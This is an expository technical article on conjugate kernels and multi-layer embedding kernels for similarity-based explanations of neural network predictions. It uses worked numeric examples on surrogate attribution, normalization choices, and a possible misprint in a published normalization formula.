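# Conjugate kernels and embedding kernels: explaining neural network predictions by similarity in hidden-layer features

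## Explaining a prediction by similarity to training examples

The conjugate kernel and the embedding kernel measure how similar two inputs are inside a trained neural network. Both compare activations, the numbers that the network's hidden layers compute from an input. The conjugate kernel uses only the last hidden layer, while the embedding kernel adds up the comparison over several layers. Researchers in explainable AI use such measures to explain a single prediction by pointing to similar training examples. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical form of these explanations, in which the classifier labels a picture "cat" because similar pictures in its training set were also cats.

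Explanations that point to similar training examples are easy to follow because people often decide by recalling earlier cases. Hanawa and colleagues cite a report that users place more confidence in predictions when they see similar cases than when they see a list of contributing features. That confidence is only weak evidence that the explanation is right. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) also points out that users are unlikely to accept one case as an explanation for another if they cannot see why the two count as similar. The value of the explanation therefore depends heavily on where the similarity score comes from.

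### Features, logits and softmax

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, base their method on dividing a neural classifier into a feature extractor and an output layer. The feature extractor consists of every layer up to and including the last hidden one, and turns an input x into a vector h(x), the final features. The output layer computes a number for each class, called its logit, by taking a weighted sum of those features and usually adding a constant (the bias). The softmax function converts the logits into positive confidences that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

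Suppose a network sorts photos into cats and dogs and has only two final features, where a real one would have hundreds. A new photo has the features (3, 1). For "cat" the output layer has the weights (0.7, −0.2) and the bias 0.3, and for "dog" the weights (−0.3, 0.6) and the bias −0.3. Then:

cat logit = 0.7 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 = 2.2

dog logit = −0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.6

Softmax gives "cat" a confidence of 9.03 / (9.03 + 0.55), or about 94%. This confidence depends only on the gap of 2.8 between the logits, so adding five to both would not change it.

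### Kernels and Gram matrices

A kernel is a function of two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, write it as

k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩

where Φ, the feature map, is whatever rule turns an input into a vector. The Gram matrix is the table of kernel values for every pair of points in a dataset.

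A kernel's Gram matrix must meet a condition that not every table of similarity scores meets. If we assign any coefficient to each data point, multiply each entry of the matrix by the coefficients of its row and column, and add the results, the total can never be negative, because it equals the squared length of a combination of feature vectors. Hofmann and colleagues show that, conversely, any symmetric function whose Gram matrices always meet this condition is an inner product under some feature map. Sums of kernels also meet it, so an analyst can add kernels from different layers and still have a kernel.

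Let the cat-and-dog network have three training photos: A, a cat with final features (3, 0); B, a cat with (2, 1); and C, a dog with (0, 2). With h as the feature map, k(A, B) = 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6, and the full Gram matrix is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The new photo, at (3, 1), has kernel values of 9 with A, 7 with B and 2 with C. A's value is the highest because A has the longest feature vector, and length increases the size of an inner product. Dividing each value by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.95 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.32 for C. B is therefore the closest by cosine, even though the network and features are the same.

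### From similarities to a prediction

A classifier can be built from similarities. The simplest one in Hofmann and colleagues averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. This rule can be computed from kernel values alone, as the input's average similarity to one class, minus its average similarity to the other, plus a constant. For the new photo, the result is 8 − 2 − 1.25 = 4.75, which is positive, so the rule classifies the photo as a cat.

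That rule gives every photo in a class the same say. The kernel linear surrogate replaces the equal shares with fitted weights. A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the network so that its structure can serve as an explanation, and Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, define theirs as

kGLM(x) = W k(x, X) + b

Here X stands for the N training inputs and k(x, X) for the list of kernel values between x and each of them. The matrix W has one row per class and one column per training point, and b holds one bias per class. The kernel comes from the trained network and stays fixed. Engel and colleagues fit only W and b, by minimizing the usual classification loss on the network's training set.

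Because the surrogate is a plain sum, it splits into one term per training point. The attribution of class c to training point i is

A(x, x_i)[c] = W[c,i] k(x, x_i) + b[c]/N

The last term hands each training point an equal share of the bias. Adding the attributions over all N points therefore restores the whole bias and gives exactly the surrogate's logit for class c. In the example, let the surrogate have the biases 0.3 for "cat" and −0.3 for "dog", so that each photo receives 0.1 or −0.1, and let it have the weights in this table:

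| Training photo | Kernel value with new photo | Weight for "cat" | Attribution, "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Attribution, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 − 0.1 = −1.0 |
| B (cat) | 7 | 0.2 | 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 | 0 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| C (dog) | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Sum | | | 2.2 | | −0.6 |

The sums match the network's logits because the example uses convenient weights. A surrogate fitted to a real network usually only approximates it. The surrogate's faithfulness is how closely its outputs match the network's on each input.

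A has the larger kernel value, yet B contributes more to the cat logit. Yeh and colleagues observe that, in their decomposition, a training point needs both a large weight and a high similarity to contribute much. They call points with negative contributions inhibitory, and a list of only supporting examples would miss them. In one of their examples, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The most inhibitory training images showed antelopes alongside other animals, and were labeled as the other animal.

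Even the ranking of supporting examples depends on whether we explain the cat logit or the gap between the cat and dog logits, which determines the confidence. B adds more to the cat logit than A does, but A contributes more to the gap. A adds 1.0 to the cat logit and subtracts 1.0 from the dog logit, so it accounts for 2.0 of the 2.8 gap, compared with 1.6 for B.

### How much the weights mean

*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) gives a principled argument for attributions that multiply a weight by a kernel value. It lists five conditions for a scheme that scores training points, and proves that a scheme meets all five if and only if it has this form, with a weight that does not depend on the test input. Some of the conditions are easy to accept, such as that a small change to the test input should produce only a small change in the scores,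 and that a training point with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. Another condition requires the product of scores around any cycle of training points to equal the product in the opposite direction. It is harder to see why someone who wasn't already thinking of kernels would require this. The theorem also does not determine which kernel to use.

A separate condition requires the scores to add up to the model's output. Tsai and colleagues note that this can hold exactly only when a weighted sum of kernel values can reproduce the model's function. Otherwise, even the best weighted sum only approximates that function.

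Another weakness is that different weights can give the same predictions, as the three photos show. Four times A's feature vector, minus six times B's, plus three times C's, is zero, so adding any multiple of (4, −6, 3) to the cat weights changes none of the surrogate's cat logits, for this photo or any other. Adding one twentieth of it changes the cat weights to 0.3, −0.1 and −0.05, and the attributions to 2.8 for A, −0.6 for B and 0.0 for C, which still sum to 2.2. B's attribution, previously the largest positive one, is now negative.

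Tsai and colleagues prove the general statement. The situation is common and arises whenever a dataset has more training points than the feature vector has entries. The standard penalty in kernel regression does not single out one of the equivalent solutions, since it is the same for all of them. Tsai and colleagues therefore adopt a convention and use weights proportional to the derivative of the fitting loss at each training point. This convention is sensible but not the only possible one, so anyone reading a table of attributions should know which one its author used.

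Engel and colleagues say they have no guarantee that the surrogate "reasons" as the network does. Close agreement between the two models' outputs makes the surrogate's sum a candidate explanation of the network's prediction. Engel and colleagues suggest testing whether the two "reason" alike for each pair of network and surrogate.

### Similarity, attribution and influence

Three questions about a prediction sound alike but have different answers: which training points look most similar to the input, which carry the most weight in a surrogate's sum, and which would change the prediction if someone removed them and retrained the network.

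Similarity needs nothing beyond the kernel. An analyst computes k(x, x_i) for every training point and sorts the list, without using labels or weights.

Attribution also needs fitted weights, and it can rank training examples differently than similarity does, as A and B show. In a large dataset, the nearest neighbours may also account for very little of the total. In the attributions that Engel and colleagues plotted for their gradient-based kernel, the bulk of each class dominated the logits, and no small group of training points ever did. They think showing the top few images without that context could be misleading.

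Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define a training point's influence by how the model's predictions would change if it were trained without that point. Retraining once per point takes too much computation, so they estimate the change from derivatives of the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, their formula contains a product of the training and test inputs, but it also gives more influence to training points that the model fits badly. It also includes the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, to account for how strongly the remaining data limit the change.

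Both additions matter in practice. Koh and Liang trained such a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images cannot be negative, and by that measure every training 7 supports a test image of a 7. According to the influence calculation, however, many training 7s made the correct answer less likely. The theory behind this calculation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that the parameters are at its minimum. Deep networks do not satisfy these assumptions, but Koh and Liang report useful approximations for them too.

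Under one special arrangement similarity and influence coincide. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, treat influence as undefined until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data and the retraining process. They then construct a specification that fits feature similarity. Freeze the features, take a linear output f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector, and make one gradient step of size η that raises the output at training point x_k. The step adds ηφ(x_k) to w, so the output at a query q rises by

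η ⟨φ(q), φ(x_k)⟩

which is the kernel value times a constant. The result is exact, but the step ignores labels. With η = 0.1, a step on photo C raises the new photo's output by 0.2 even if that output is the score for "cat", and C is a dog. Ordinary training on C, with its label, would push the cat score at C down.

Training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, and an example's influence can differ between them. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore defines an example's influence by its effect on the distribution of trained models.

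Current systems still present attribution and similarity together. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model designed for interpretability, as both attributing outputs to training data and letting users retrieve similar training data. Such retrieval identifies similar text, but showing that the text shaped the output would take separate evidence.

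### Choosing what counts as alike

*Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) describes each kernel as having its own geometry and notion of similarity. An inner product of raw pixels may be high for two photos because both have a bright background. Using that score to explain a prediction implies that the network also treats the photos as similar, which may be false.

Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen similarity metrics and checked, among other things, how often the most similar training example belonged to the class that the model had predicted. On average, it did so 58% of the time with the inner product of final features, 89% with the cosine of the same features, and 99.6% with the cosine between gradients of the loss. The gradient of the loss depends on the label, which gives that last metric an advantage on a test about labels. Engel and colleagues object to using this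 test to judge a kernel's quality, because a kernel can identify the right class without matching what the network does on individual inputs.

Most research uses either hidden activations or parameter gradients as features. Hidden activations are the values the network computes from an input, and a single forward pass produces them. Parameter gradients measure how the network's outputs would shift if each of its parameters changed slightly, so two inputs count as similar when the same small parameter changes affect their outputs in the same way. Gradient features cover every layer, but each vector has as many entries as the network has parameters, often many millions, and computing them for every class and every training point takes a lot of computation.

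## The conjugate kernel, built from the final hidden layer

The simplest kernel built from hidden activations uses the final features h(x) as its feature map. The conjugate kernel (CK) of two inputs is

CK(x, x′) = ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩

The kernel values in the cat-and-dog example were CK values because they came from that network's final features. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, use "conjugate kernel" for the whole Gram matrix of these inner products. They divide the activations by the square root of the layer's width so that kernel values don't grow just because a layer has more units. This scaling multiplies every kernel value by the same constant, which doesn't change rankings, and a fitted surrogate's weights compensate for it.

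If the output layer has a bias, the kernel gains a constant. Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, write it as

CK(x, x′) = 1 + ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩

They use the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the output layer's parameters as features, which makes the CK one term of the tangent kernel. Raising the weight on a feature by a small amount changes the output by that amount times the feature, so the derivative with respect to the weight is the feature. Raising the bias changes the output equally for every input, so its derivative is 1, and the product of two such derivatives is the extra 1.

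The CK also measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together when only the output layer varies. Suppose we keep the hidden layers fixed and draw the output weights and the bias independently at random, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If we multiply the outputs for x and x′ and average over the draws, the terms that mix two different parameters vanish and the squared parameters average to 1, which leaves 1 + ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩.

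The normalized CK is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, the measure that put B ahead of A in the cat-and-dog example. Engel and colleagues use this form and leave out the extra 1. Including the 1 before normalizing would raise the cosine between the new photo and the dog C from 0.32 to 0.40, while the cosines with the cats A and B would change by less than 0.01. Published CK values are comparable only if they were computed with the same convention.

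### Computing the kernel

To build the Gram matrix, an analyst runs each of the N inputs through the network once, stopping before the output layer. The resulting feature vectors form the rows of an N × d matrix H, where d is the width of the last hidden layer. The product H Hᵀ contains the CK value for every pair of inputs, and a bias adds 1 to each entry. To compare a new input with these N, the analyst runs it through the network in the same way and multiplies H by its feature vector.

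Qadeer and colleagues point out that finding the CK for a pair of inputs takes the same amount of computation as evaluating the network on them, because evaluating the network already produces the final features.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 training images and the network has 512 final features. H then has about 26 million entries, and the Gram matrix has 2.5 billion. Storing H and computing rows of the Gram matrix when needed is usually better. The Gram matrix adds no information, because its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed the number of features, which is 512 here, or 513 with the bias. Normalizing only rescales rows and columns, so it does not raise the rank.

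### The kernel of a random, infinitely wide network

Theorists also use the name "conjugate kernel" for a kernel that involves no trained network. *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (Cho and Saul, 2009) introduced a family of kernels that mimic the computation in large neural networks, and used them in classifiers such as support vector machines. These arc-cosine kernels average over random weights instead of using learned ones. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) extended the idea to many architectures, including convolutional ones. For each activation function, it defines a "dual activation", which converts the similarity of two inputs before a layer into their average similarity after it. *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) calls the same function the "conjugate activation", and uses "conjugate kernel space"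 for the set of functions that the resulting kernel can express.

This kernel depends on the architecture and the activation function, but not on training data. For the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, it has a closed formula. Let a hidden unit have weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let t be the angle between the inputs x and x′, in radians. The product of the unit's outputs on the two inputs, averaged over the random weights, is

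|x| |x′| (sin t + (π − t) cos t) / (2π)

*Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011) uses a version twice as large, so that the kernel value of an input with itself equals the input's squared length. The factor of two cancels in the normalized kernel.

Take two inputs at right angles. Their own inner product is zero, so by that measure they have nothing in common. At t = π/2 the sine is 1 and the cosine is 0, and the formula gives

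|x| |x′| / (2π) ≈ 0.159 |x| |x′|

For an input with itself, t = 0 and the formula gives |x|²/2. The normalized value is therefore

(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

An untrained network already assigns these inputs a similarity of 0.32. ReLU outputs are never negative, so every unit active for both inputs adds to the inner product and none subtracts from it.

More layers raise the value further. In a fully connected network, the formula applies again at each layer, with the previous layer's normalized value as the new cosine. For inputs at right angles, the normalized value is 0.32 after one random layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Daniely and colleagues note that the kernel of a fully connected network degenerates as the number of layers grows very large, and with ReLU the values for all pairs approach 1. An analyst therefore needs a baseline to interpret a normalized CK, such as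 the typical value between unrelated inputs in the same network, because a value of 0.6 does not mean that two inputs are 60% alike.

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, connect this kernel to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with a kernel giving their covariances. As the layers of a randomly initialized network become infinitely wide, the network converges to a Gaussian process whose kernel is the expected CK. The CK appears here because, as calculated above, it is the covariance over random output layers when the features are fixed. With infinitely many units, it no longer depends on the particular random features.

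The limiting kernel is useful to theorists because it describes the network at the start of training. Daniely and colleagues prove that adjusting only the output layer of a sufficiently large random network can approximate any function in the kernel space. Daniely proves that ordinary training of all the layers also learns such functions if the network is large enough and the training steps are small and numerous enough. This guarantee covers only a small part of what a network can compute. Daniely measures the difference by capacity, which is roughly the number of examples needed to learn any task in a class. For a two-layer ReLU network with n hidden units, the capacity covered by the guarantee grows as the cube root of n, while the capacity of everything the network can express grows as n².

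### The kernel of a finite trained network

Explaining a prediction requires the empirical CK, which uses the final hidden-layer features of the trained network that made the prediction. Fan and Wang use the name "conjugate kernel" only for this finite-width kernel, and the term has that meaning below.

Daniely and colleagues prove that the empirical kernel of a randomly initialized ReLU network is probably within ε of the limiting kernel on a given pair of inputs if the network is wide enough. The required width grows with the square of the depth and with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many units per layer.

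Small errors on individual pairs can still add up over a whole Gram matrix. Fan and Wang study random networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of training points, which they consider arguably closer to practice than infinite width. They calculate the distribution of the CK's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the similarity lies along different patterns across the dataset. Even with a linear activation function, where the infinite-width limit is the Gram matrix of the inputs, the finite network's eigenvalues contain additional noise.

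Training then changes the kernel. In one simulation, Fan and Wang drew 1,000 random inputs, labeled them with the output of a single artificial neuron, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 800 units each. A few eigenvalues of the CK grew far larger than the rest, and the top two eigenvectors accounted for 96% of the variance in the training labels. The CK changed in similar ways when they trained a network to separate two classes of photos. Their theorems cover only random weights, and these tasks are simple. Still, a kernel averaged over random weights could not have acquired this structure, because it does not depend on the labels.

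An explanation based on the trained CK has the same dependence. Two cat photos may have a high CK value partly because training with the label "cat" brought their features together, even if a person would notice no resemblance. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all examples of a class have nearly the same final features.

### When a surrogate equals the network

A kernel linear surrogate based on the unnormalized CK can match the network exactly. Take a single class, for which the network computes the logit w · h(x) + c, where w holds the output weights and c is the bias. Let the surrogate give training point i the weight a_i and have the bias b. Its logit is

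Σ a_i ⟨h(x_i), h(x)⟩ + b = ⟨Σ a_i h(x_i), h(x)⟩ + b

The right-hand side has the form of an output layer. Its weight vector is v = Σ a_i h(x_i), a linear combination of the training points' features. All such combinations form the span of those features.

An unnormalized CK surrogate can equal the network's output layer if and only if the output weights w lie in the span of the training features. If w lies in the span, some choice of the a_i makes v equal to w, and setting b = c then makes the surrogate's logit equal the network's on every input. Conversely, suppose the two logits agree for every possible feature vector. Setting all the features to 0 shows that b = c. Setting each feature in turn to 1 and the others to 0 then shows that v = w, so w must lie in the span.

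The condition is easy to meet when a dataset has many more training points than the layer has features. It can fail if, for instance, one feature is zero for every training point. Suppose the training points have features (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the output weights are (1, 3) with no bias. Every available v then has a second entry of zero. With v = (1, 0), the surrogate still matches the network's logits of 1 and 2 on the training points. But on a new input with features (1, 1), the network's logit is 4 and the surrogate's is 1.

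Weighted sums of kernel values can always match the network's outputs on the training set. Qadeer and colleagues derive this from a standard fact about matrices, which implies that these sums can produce exactly the same outputs on the training points as an output layer without a separate bias. Perfect agreement on training data is therefore not evidence that the training features span the output weights.

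Even when exact weights exist, fitting may not find them. Qadeer and colleagues observe that training a model on the CK amounts to training the network's output layer further. In their experiments, the resulting models were more accurate than the networks from which they took the kernel, so they were different functions from those networks. Fitting to the training labels, as Engel and colleagues do, can recover the network's own output weights only if those weights already minimize the same loss. To explain the existing network, an analyst can instead solve Σ a_i h(x_i) = w directly.

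### The same function with different attributions

That equation usually has many solutions. Let three training points have the features (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and let the output weights be (1, −1), with no bias. A test input with features (1, 0) has a logit of 1. Two sets of surrogate weights both reproduce the output weights:

½ × (2, 0) + 0 × (1, 1) − ½ × (0, 2) = (1, −1)

1 × (2, 0) − 1 × (1, 1) + 0 × (0, 2) = (1, −1)

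They divide the logit differently:

| Training features | Kernel value with (1, 0) | First weights | Attribution | Second weights | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1 | | 1 |

The point at (1, 1) contributes nothing to the prediction under the first weights, but is evidence against the class under the second. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights gives another exact solution, so this middle point's attribution can take any value.

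Both surrogates equal the network on every input, so the ambiguity does not come from approximation, and no measure of faithfulness can favor either one. A penalty on the squared size of the weights would select the first set, but the analyst chooses that penalty, and the network's predictions do not require it.

Adding up the attributions within each class does not solve the problem either. Suppose the first two training points are cats, the third is a dog, and a test input has features (1, 1). Its kernel value with each training point is 2, and the network's logit is 0. With the first weights, the cats together contribute 1 and the dog contributes −1. With the second, the cats contribute 2 and −2 and the dog contributes 0, so both class totals are 0. The same logit can therefore be explained by opposing evidence from the two classes or by opposing evidence within the cat class.

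The extra 1 for the bias removes some of this freedom. In the photo example, the alternative weights came from adding multiples of (4, −6, 3), whose entries sum to 1. If the kernel includes the extra 1 and the surrogate has no separate bias, adding one of these multiples changes the logit, so the ambiguity disappears. The entries of (1, −2, 1) sum to zero, so the ambiguity remains here. In a large dataset, the extra 1 removes very little of the freedom. With 50,000 training points and a rank of at most 513, the surrogate's weights can vary in at least 49,487 independent directions for each class without changing any prediction.

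### What normalization changes

The normalized CK discards the length of the feature vectors. Two inputs with feature vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have the same cosine with every training point, so any surrogate based on the normalized CK must give them the same logits. But if a class has output weights (1, −1), the network's logits for that class are 1 and 10. If the only other class has a logit of 0, the network's confidence is 73% for the first input and more than 99.99% for the second.

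This loss may not show up in test accuracy. In a two-class network without biases, the direction of the feature vector alone decides the class, so a normalized surrogate can predict every class correctly and still get the confidences wrong. With biases, the vector's length can also affect the class. For example, an output bias of −5 would turn the logits of 1 and 10 into −4 and 5, which puts the two inputs in different classes. Including the extra 1 before normalizing keeps some information about length, since the cosine between the two feature vectors is then 0.77 instead of 1.

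Engel and colleagues give several reasons for normalizing their kernels. Cosines are easy to interpret geometrically, and machine-learning practitioners commonly keep features within a small range. Normalizing can also stop training points with very long vectors from dominating the kernel, and cosines did better in tests by Hanawa and colleagues. It also ensures that an input has the maximum similarity, 1, with an identical copy of itself. With the unnormalized CK, a different input can score higher than the copy. In the Gram matrix of the three photos, B has a kernel value of 5 with itself and 6 with A, so a search for the photo most similar to B would return A.

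These are good reasons for using cosines to retrieve similar examples, but weaker reasons for using them in a surrogate. Engel and colleagues give these reasons mainly for gradient-based kernels. Their comparison of surrogates includes the CK only in normalized form, so it does not measure how normalization affects the CK's faithfulness.

The cosine divides by the lengths of two vectors, the training point's and the new input's. Dividing by the training point's length can change the ranking of training points, but it doesn't limit the surrogate, because multiplying that point's weight by the same length restores the original term. Dividing by the new input's length scales all the kernel values equally, so the ranking stays the same, but this removes the information that separated the logits of 1 and 10. An analyst can therefore rank training examples by cosine and still calculate their attributions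 with the unnormalized CK.

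## The embedding kernel, summed over many layers

Unlike the conjugate kernel, an embedding kernel (Em) also compares two inputs at earlier layers, where the network may still represent details that the final features leave out. The name comes from calling a layer's activations an "embedding" of the input. An embedding kernel is different from a kernel mean embedding, which represents a probability distribution by the average of its points' feature vectors.

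### Comparing inputs at a single layer

Let λ_ℓ(x) be the list of activations that layer ℓ computes for an input x. The single-layer embedding kernel is the cosine

E_ℓ(x, x′) = ⟨λ_ℓ(x), λ_ℓ(x′)⟩ / (|λ_ℓ(x)| |λ_ℓ(x′)|)

At the last hidden layer, this cosine is the normalized CK. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the cosine to search for the training examples from which a language model had learned a particular fact. Their model, MT5-base, computes a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. They averaged these vectors over the tokens to compare texts of different lengths.

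Akyürek and colleagues also combined layers in two ways. They either joined each example's activations from several layers into one vector and took the cosine between two examples' vectors, or took the cosine at each layer separately and added the results. The two methods can rank training examples differently.

### Adding layers together

Engel and colleagues credit the embedding kernel to Akyürek and colleagues, and define it as a sum of inner products over layers, which they then normalize. Before normalization, it is

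Em(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ ⟨λ_ℓ(x), λ_ℓ(x′)⟩

An inner product is itself a sum over matching entries, so adding the inner products of all the layers gives the same total as joining the layers' activations into one list Λ(x) and taking a single inner product:

Em(x, x′) = ⟨Λ(x), Λ(x′)⟩

Em is therefore a kernel, with the joined list as its feature map. Dividing Em by the norms of the two joined lists gives their cosine, the joined version that Akyürek and colleagues tried.

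A layer with large activations dominates this sum. Suppose the cat-and-dog network has an early layer with two activations that respond mainly to the background, and an analyst adds this layer to the final features. The new photo has the early activations (8, 6), while A has (10, 0), B has (0, 10) and C has (6, 8). The similarities to the new photo are then:

| Training photo | Early inner product | Final inner product | Sum | Cosine of joined lists | Average of the two cosines |
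|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | 80 | 9 | 89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| B (cat) | 60 | 7 | 67 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| C (dog) | 96 | 2 | 98 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

B is the closest photo by the cosine of the final features alone. C, the dog photo, is closest when the lists are joined, because its background resembles the new photo's. A is closest when the layers' cosines are averaged.

The cosine of the joined lists is also a weighted sum of the layers' cosines. For each input, the length of a layer's activations is divided by the length of the joined list, and the layer's weight is the product of the two inputs' fractions. For the new photo and C, the early layer has a weight of 0.935 and the final layer 0.059, so the final layer hardly affects the result.

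Real networks can be just as lopsided, because early layers often have far more activations than later ones. A convolutional layer with 64 channels that keeps the 32 × 32 resolution of a small image outputs 65,536 numbers. If these are typically as large as the entries of a 512-entry final feature vector, the squared length of the layer's output is 128 times greater.

The size of a layer's activations can also be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, dividing one hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. If we do this to the early layer in the example, C's similarity to the new photo falls from 0.92 to 0.40, and C drops from first place to last. The average of the layers' cosines stays the same, because each cosine doesn't depend on the scale of its layer.

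Averaging cosines across layers also gives a valid kernel, as does any weighted sum of them with no negative weights. Weighting each layer equally is still a choice, and in a network with twenty early layers and one final layer, it would give the early layers 20/21 of the total weight.

### What happens to the surrogate

A surrogate based on the unnormalized CK can equal the network exactly if the output weights lie in the span of the training examples' final-layer features. An exact match is harder with the embedding kernel, which joins each example's early-layer and final-layer features into one list. To match the output layer for all possible activations, the surrogate's weighted sum of these lists must equal the output weights in the final-layer entries and zero in the early-layer entries.

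For the cat logit in the example, that means four equations for three photos' weights, and no set of weights satisfies them all. The same problem arises with 50,000 images and a layer of 65,536 activations. The surrogate can usually still fit the training outputs, but on new inputs its logits may vary with early activations in ways the network's do not.

Like the CK, Em needs only a forward pass, but it requires much more storage. The activations of that one convolutional layer for 50,000 images are about 3.3 billion numbers, compared with 26 million for the final features. An analyst can avoid storing every layer at once by computing each layer's Gram matrix in turn, adding it to a running total and discarding that layer's activations.

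### A problem with the published normalization

The formula for the normalized kernel in the paper by Engel and colleagues does not divide by the lengths of the joined lists. It reads

E(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ ⟨λ_ℓ(x), λ_ℓ(x′)⟩ / √( Σ_ℓ |λ_ℓ(x)|² |λ_ℓ(x′)|² )

The denominator multiplies the squared lengths of the two inputs' feature vectors within each layer, then adds the products across layers. The kernel differs from the cosine similarity of the concatenated feature vectors, whose denominator adds each input's squared lengths across layers before multiplying the two totals.

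A network with one activation in each of two layers shows the difference. Let one input have the activations 1 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 1. The sum of inner products between them is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the printed formula gives

0.2 / √(1 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.141 ≈ 1.41

For either input with itself, it gives

1.01 / √(1 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 1.01

Each input is thus more similar to the other than to itself, which is impossible for a kernel when both self-similarities are equal. With coefficients 1 and −1, the test for a valid Gram matrix gives 1.01 + 1.01 − 2 × 1.41, or about −0.81, but a kernel's total can never be negative. Dividing by the lengths of the joined lists instead gives a similarity of 0.2 / 1.01, or about 0.20, between the two inputs, and exactly 1 between each input and itself.

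The error grows with the number of layers. If an input's activations have the same length in all L layers, the printed formula gives it a similarity of √L with itself, which is 7 for 49 layers. The error is small when the activations in one layer are much longer than those in the others. For the new photo, the formula gives 0.89 with A, 0.67 with B and 0.98 with C. These values are all a little higher than the cosines in the table, but their order is the same.

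The formula may be a misprint. Engel and colleagues describe a valid procedure for their gradient-based kernel. They add the layers' Gram matrices, then divide each entry by the square roots of the two diagonal entries in its row and column. Applied to activations, this procedure gives the cosine between the two inputs' joined lists of activations. The public description of their released code, *pnnl/projection_ntk* (Georgiev, Engel and colleagues, 2023), mentions only gradient-based kernels, so it does not show which normalization produced the published embedding-kernel results.

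Either choice works for fitting the surrogate, because fitting treats kernel values as ordinary inputs and does not require a valid kernel. An analyst who wants to read the values as similarities, or use them in a method that assumes an inner product, should use the lengths of the joined lists.

### Which activations count as a layer

Summing over the layers requires choosing which outputs to record, because a single layer may involve several steps. A fully connected layer multiplies by weights, adds biases and applies an activation function, and Engel and colleagues typically recorded only the result of all three. For more complicated networks, they chose a list of recording points, balancing completeness against computing time.

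The list of layers for ResNet18, an image classifier, has 49 entries, from the first convolution to the output layer. Convolutions and the batch normalizations that follow them are separate entries. After training, batch normalization only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so the two entries hold nearly the same information.

Some entries in the list are duplicates. The network has four stages of two blocks each, and the list includes each stage as well as its last block. A stage's output is the output of its last block, so the sum counts those activations twice.

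Engel and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The list for this model has 187 entries, including word and position embeddings and, in each of twelve encoder layers, several intermediate results of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. In the standard implementation, each encoder layer's output appears under three names, those of the layer, its output module and that module's final normalization, and counting it three times triples its weight.

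Other BERT entries cannot help distinguish between inputs. A position embedding depends on a token's position, not on which token it is. If an analyst pads all sentences to the same length, the position embeddings raise the kernel value of every pair by the same amount, regardless of what the sentences contain.

Residual connections cause a less obvious kind of double counting. A residual block adds its input h to the result f(h) of its own computation, so the inner product after the block is

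⟨h + f(h), h′ + f(h′)⟩ = ⟨h, h′⟩ + ⟨h, f(h′)⟩ + ⟨f(h), h′⟩ + ⟨f(h), f(h′)⟩

The first term is the similarity before the block. If f changes the activations only slightly, each further block adds nearly the same similarity to the sum. Recording f(h) before the addition would avoid this repetition, but it would instead measure whether the block makes similar changes to both inputs. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that where they record in a branching network may affect the kernel. Their ResNet18 list includes points both before and after the addition.

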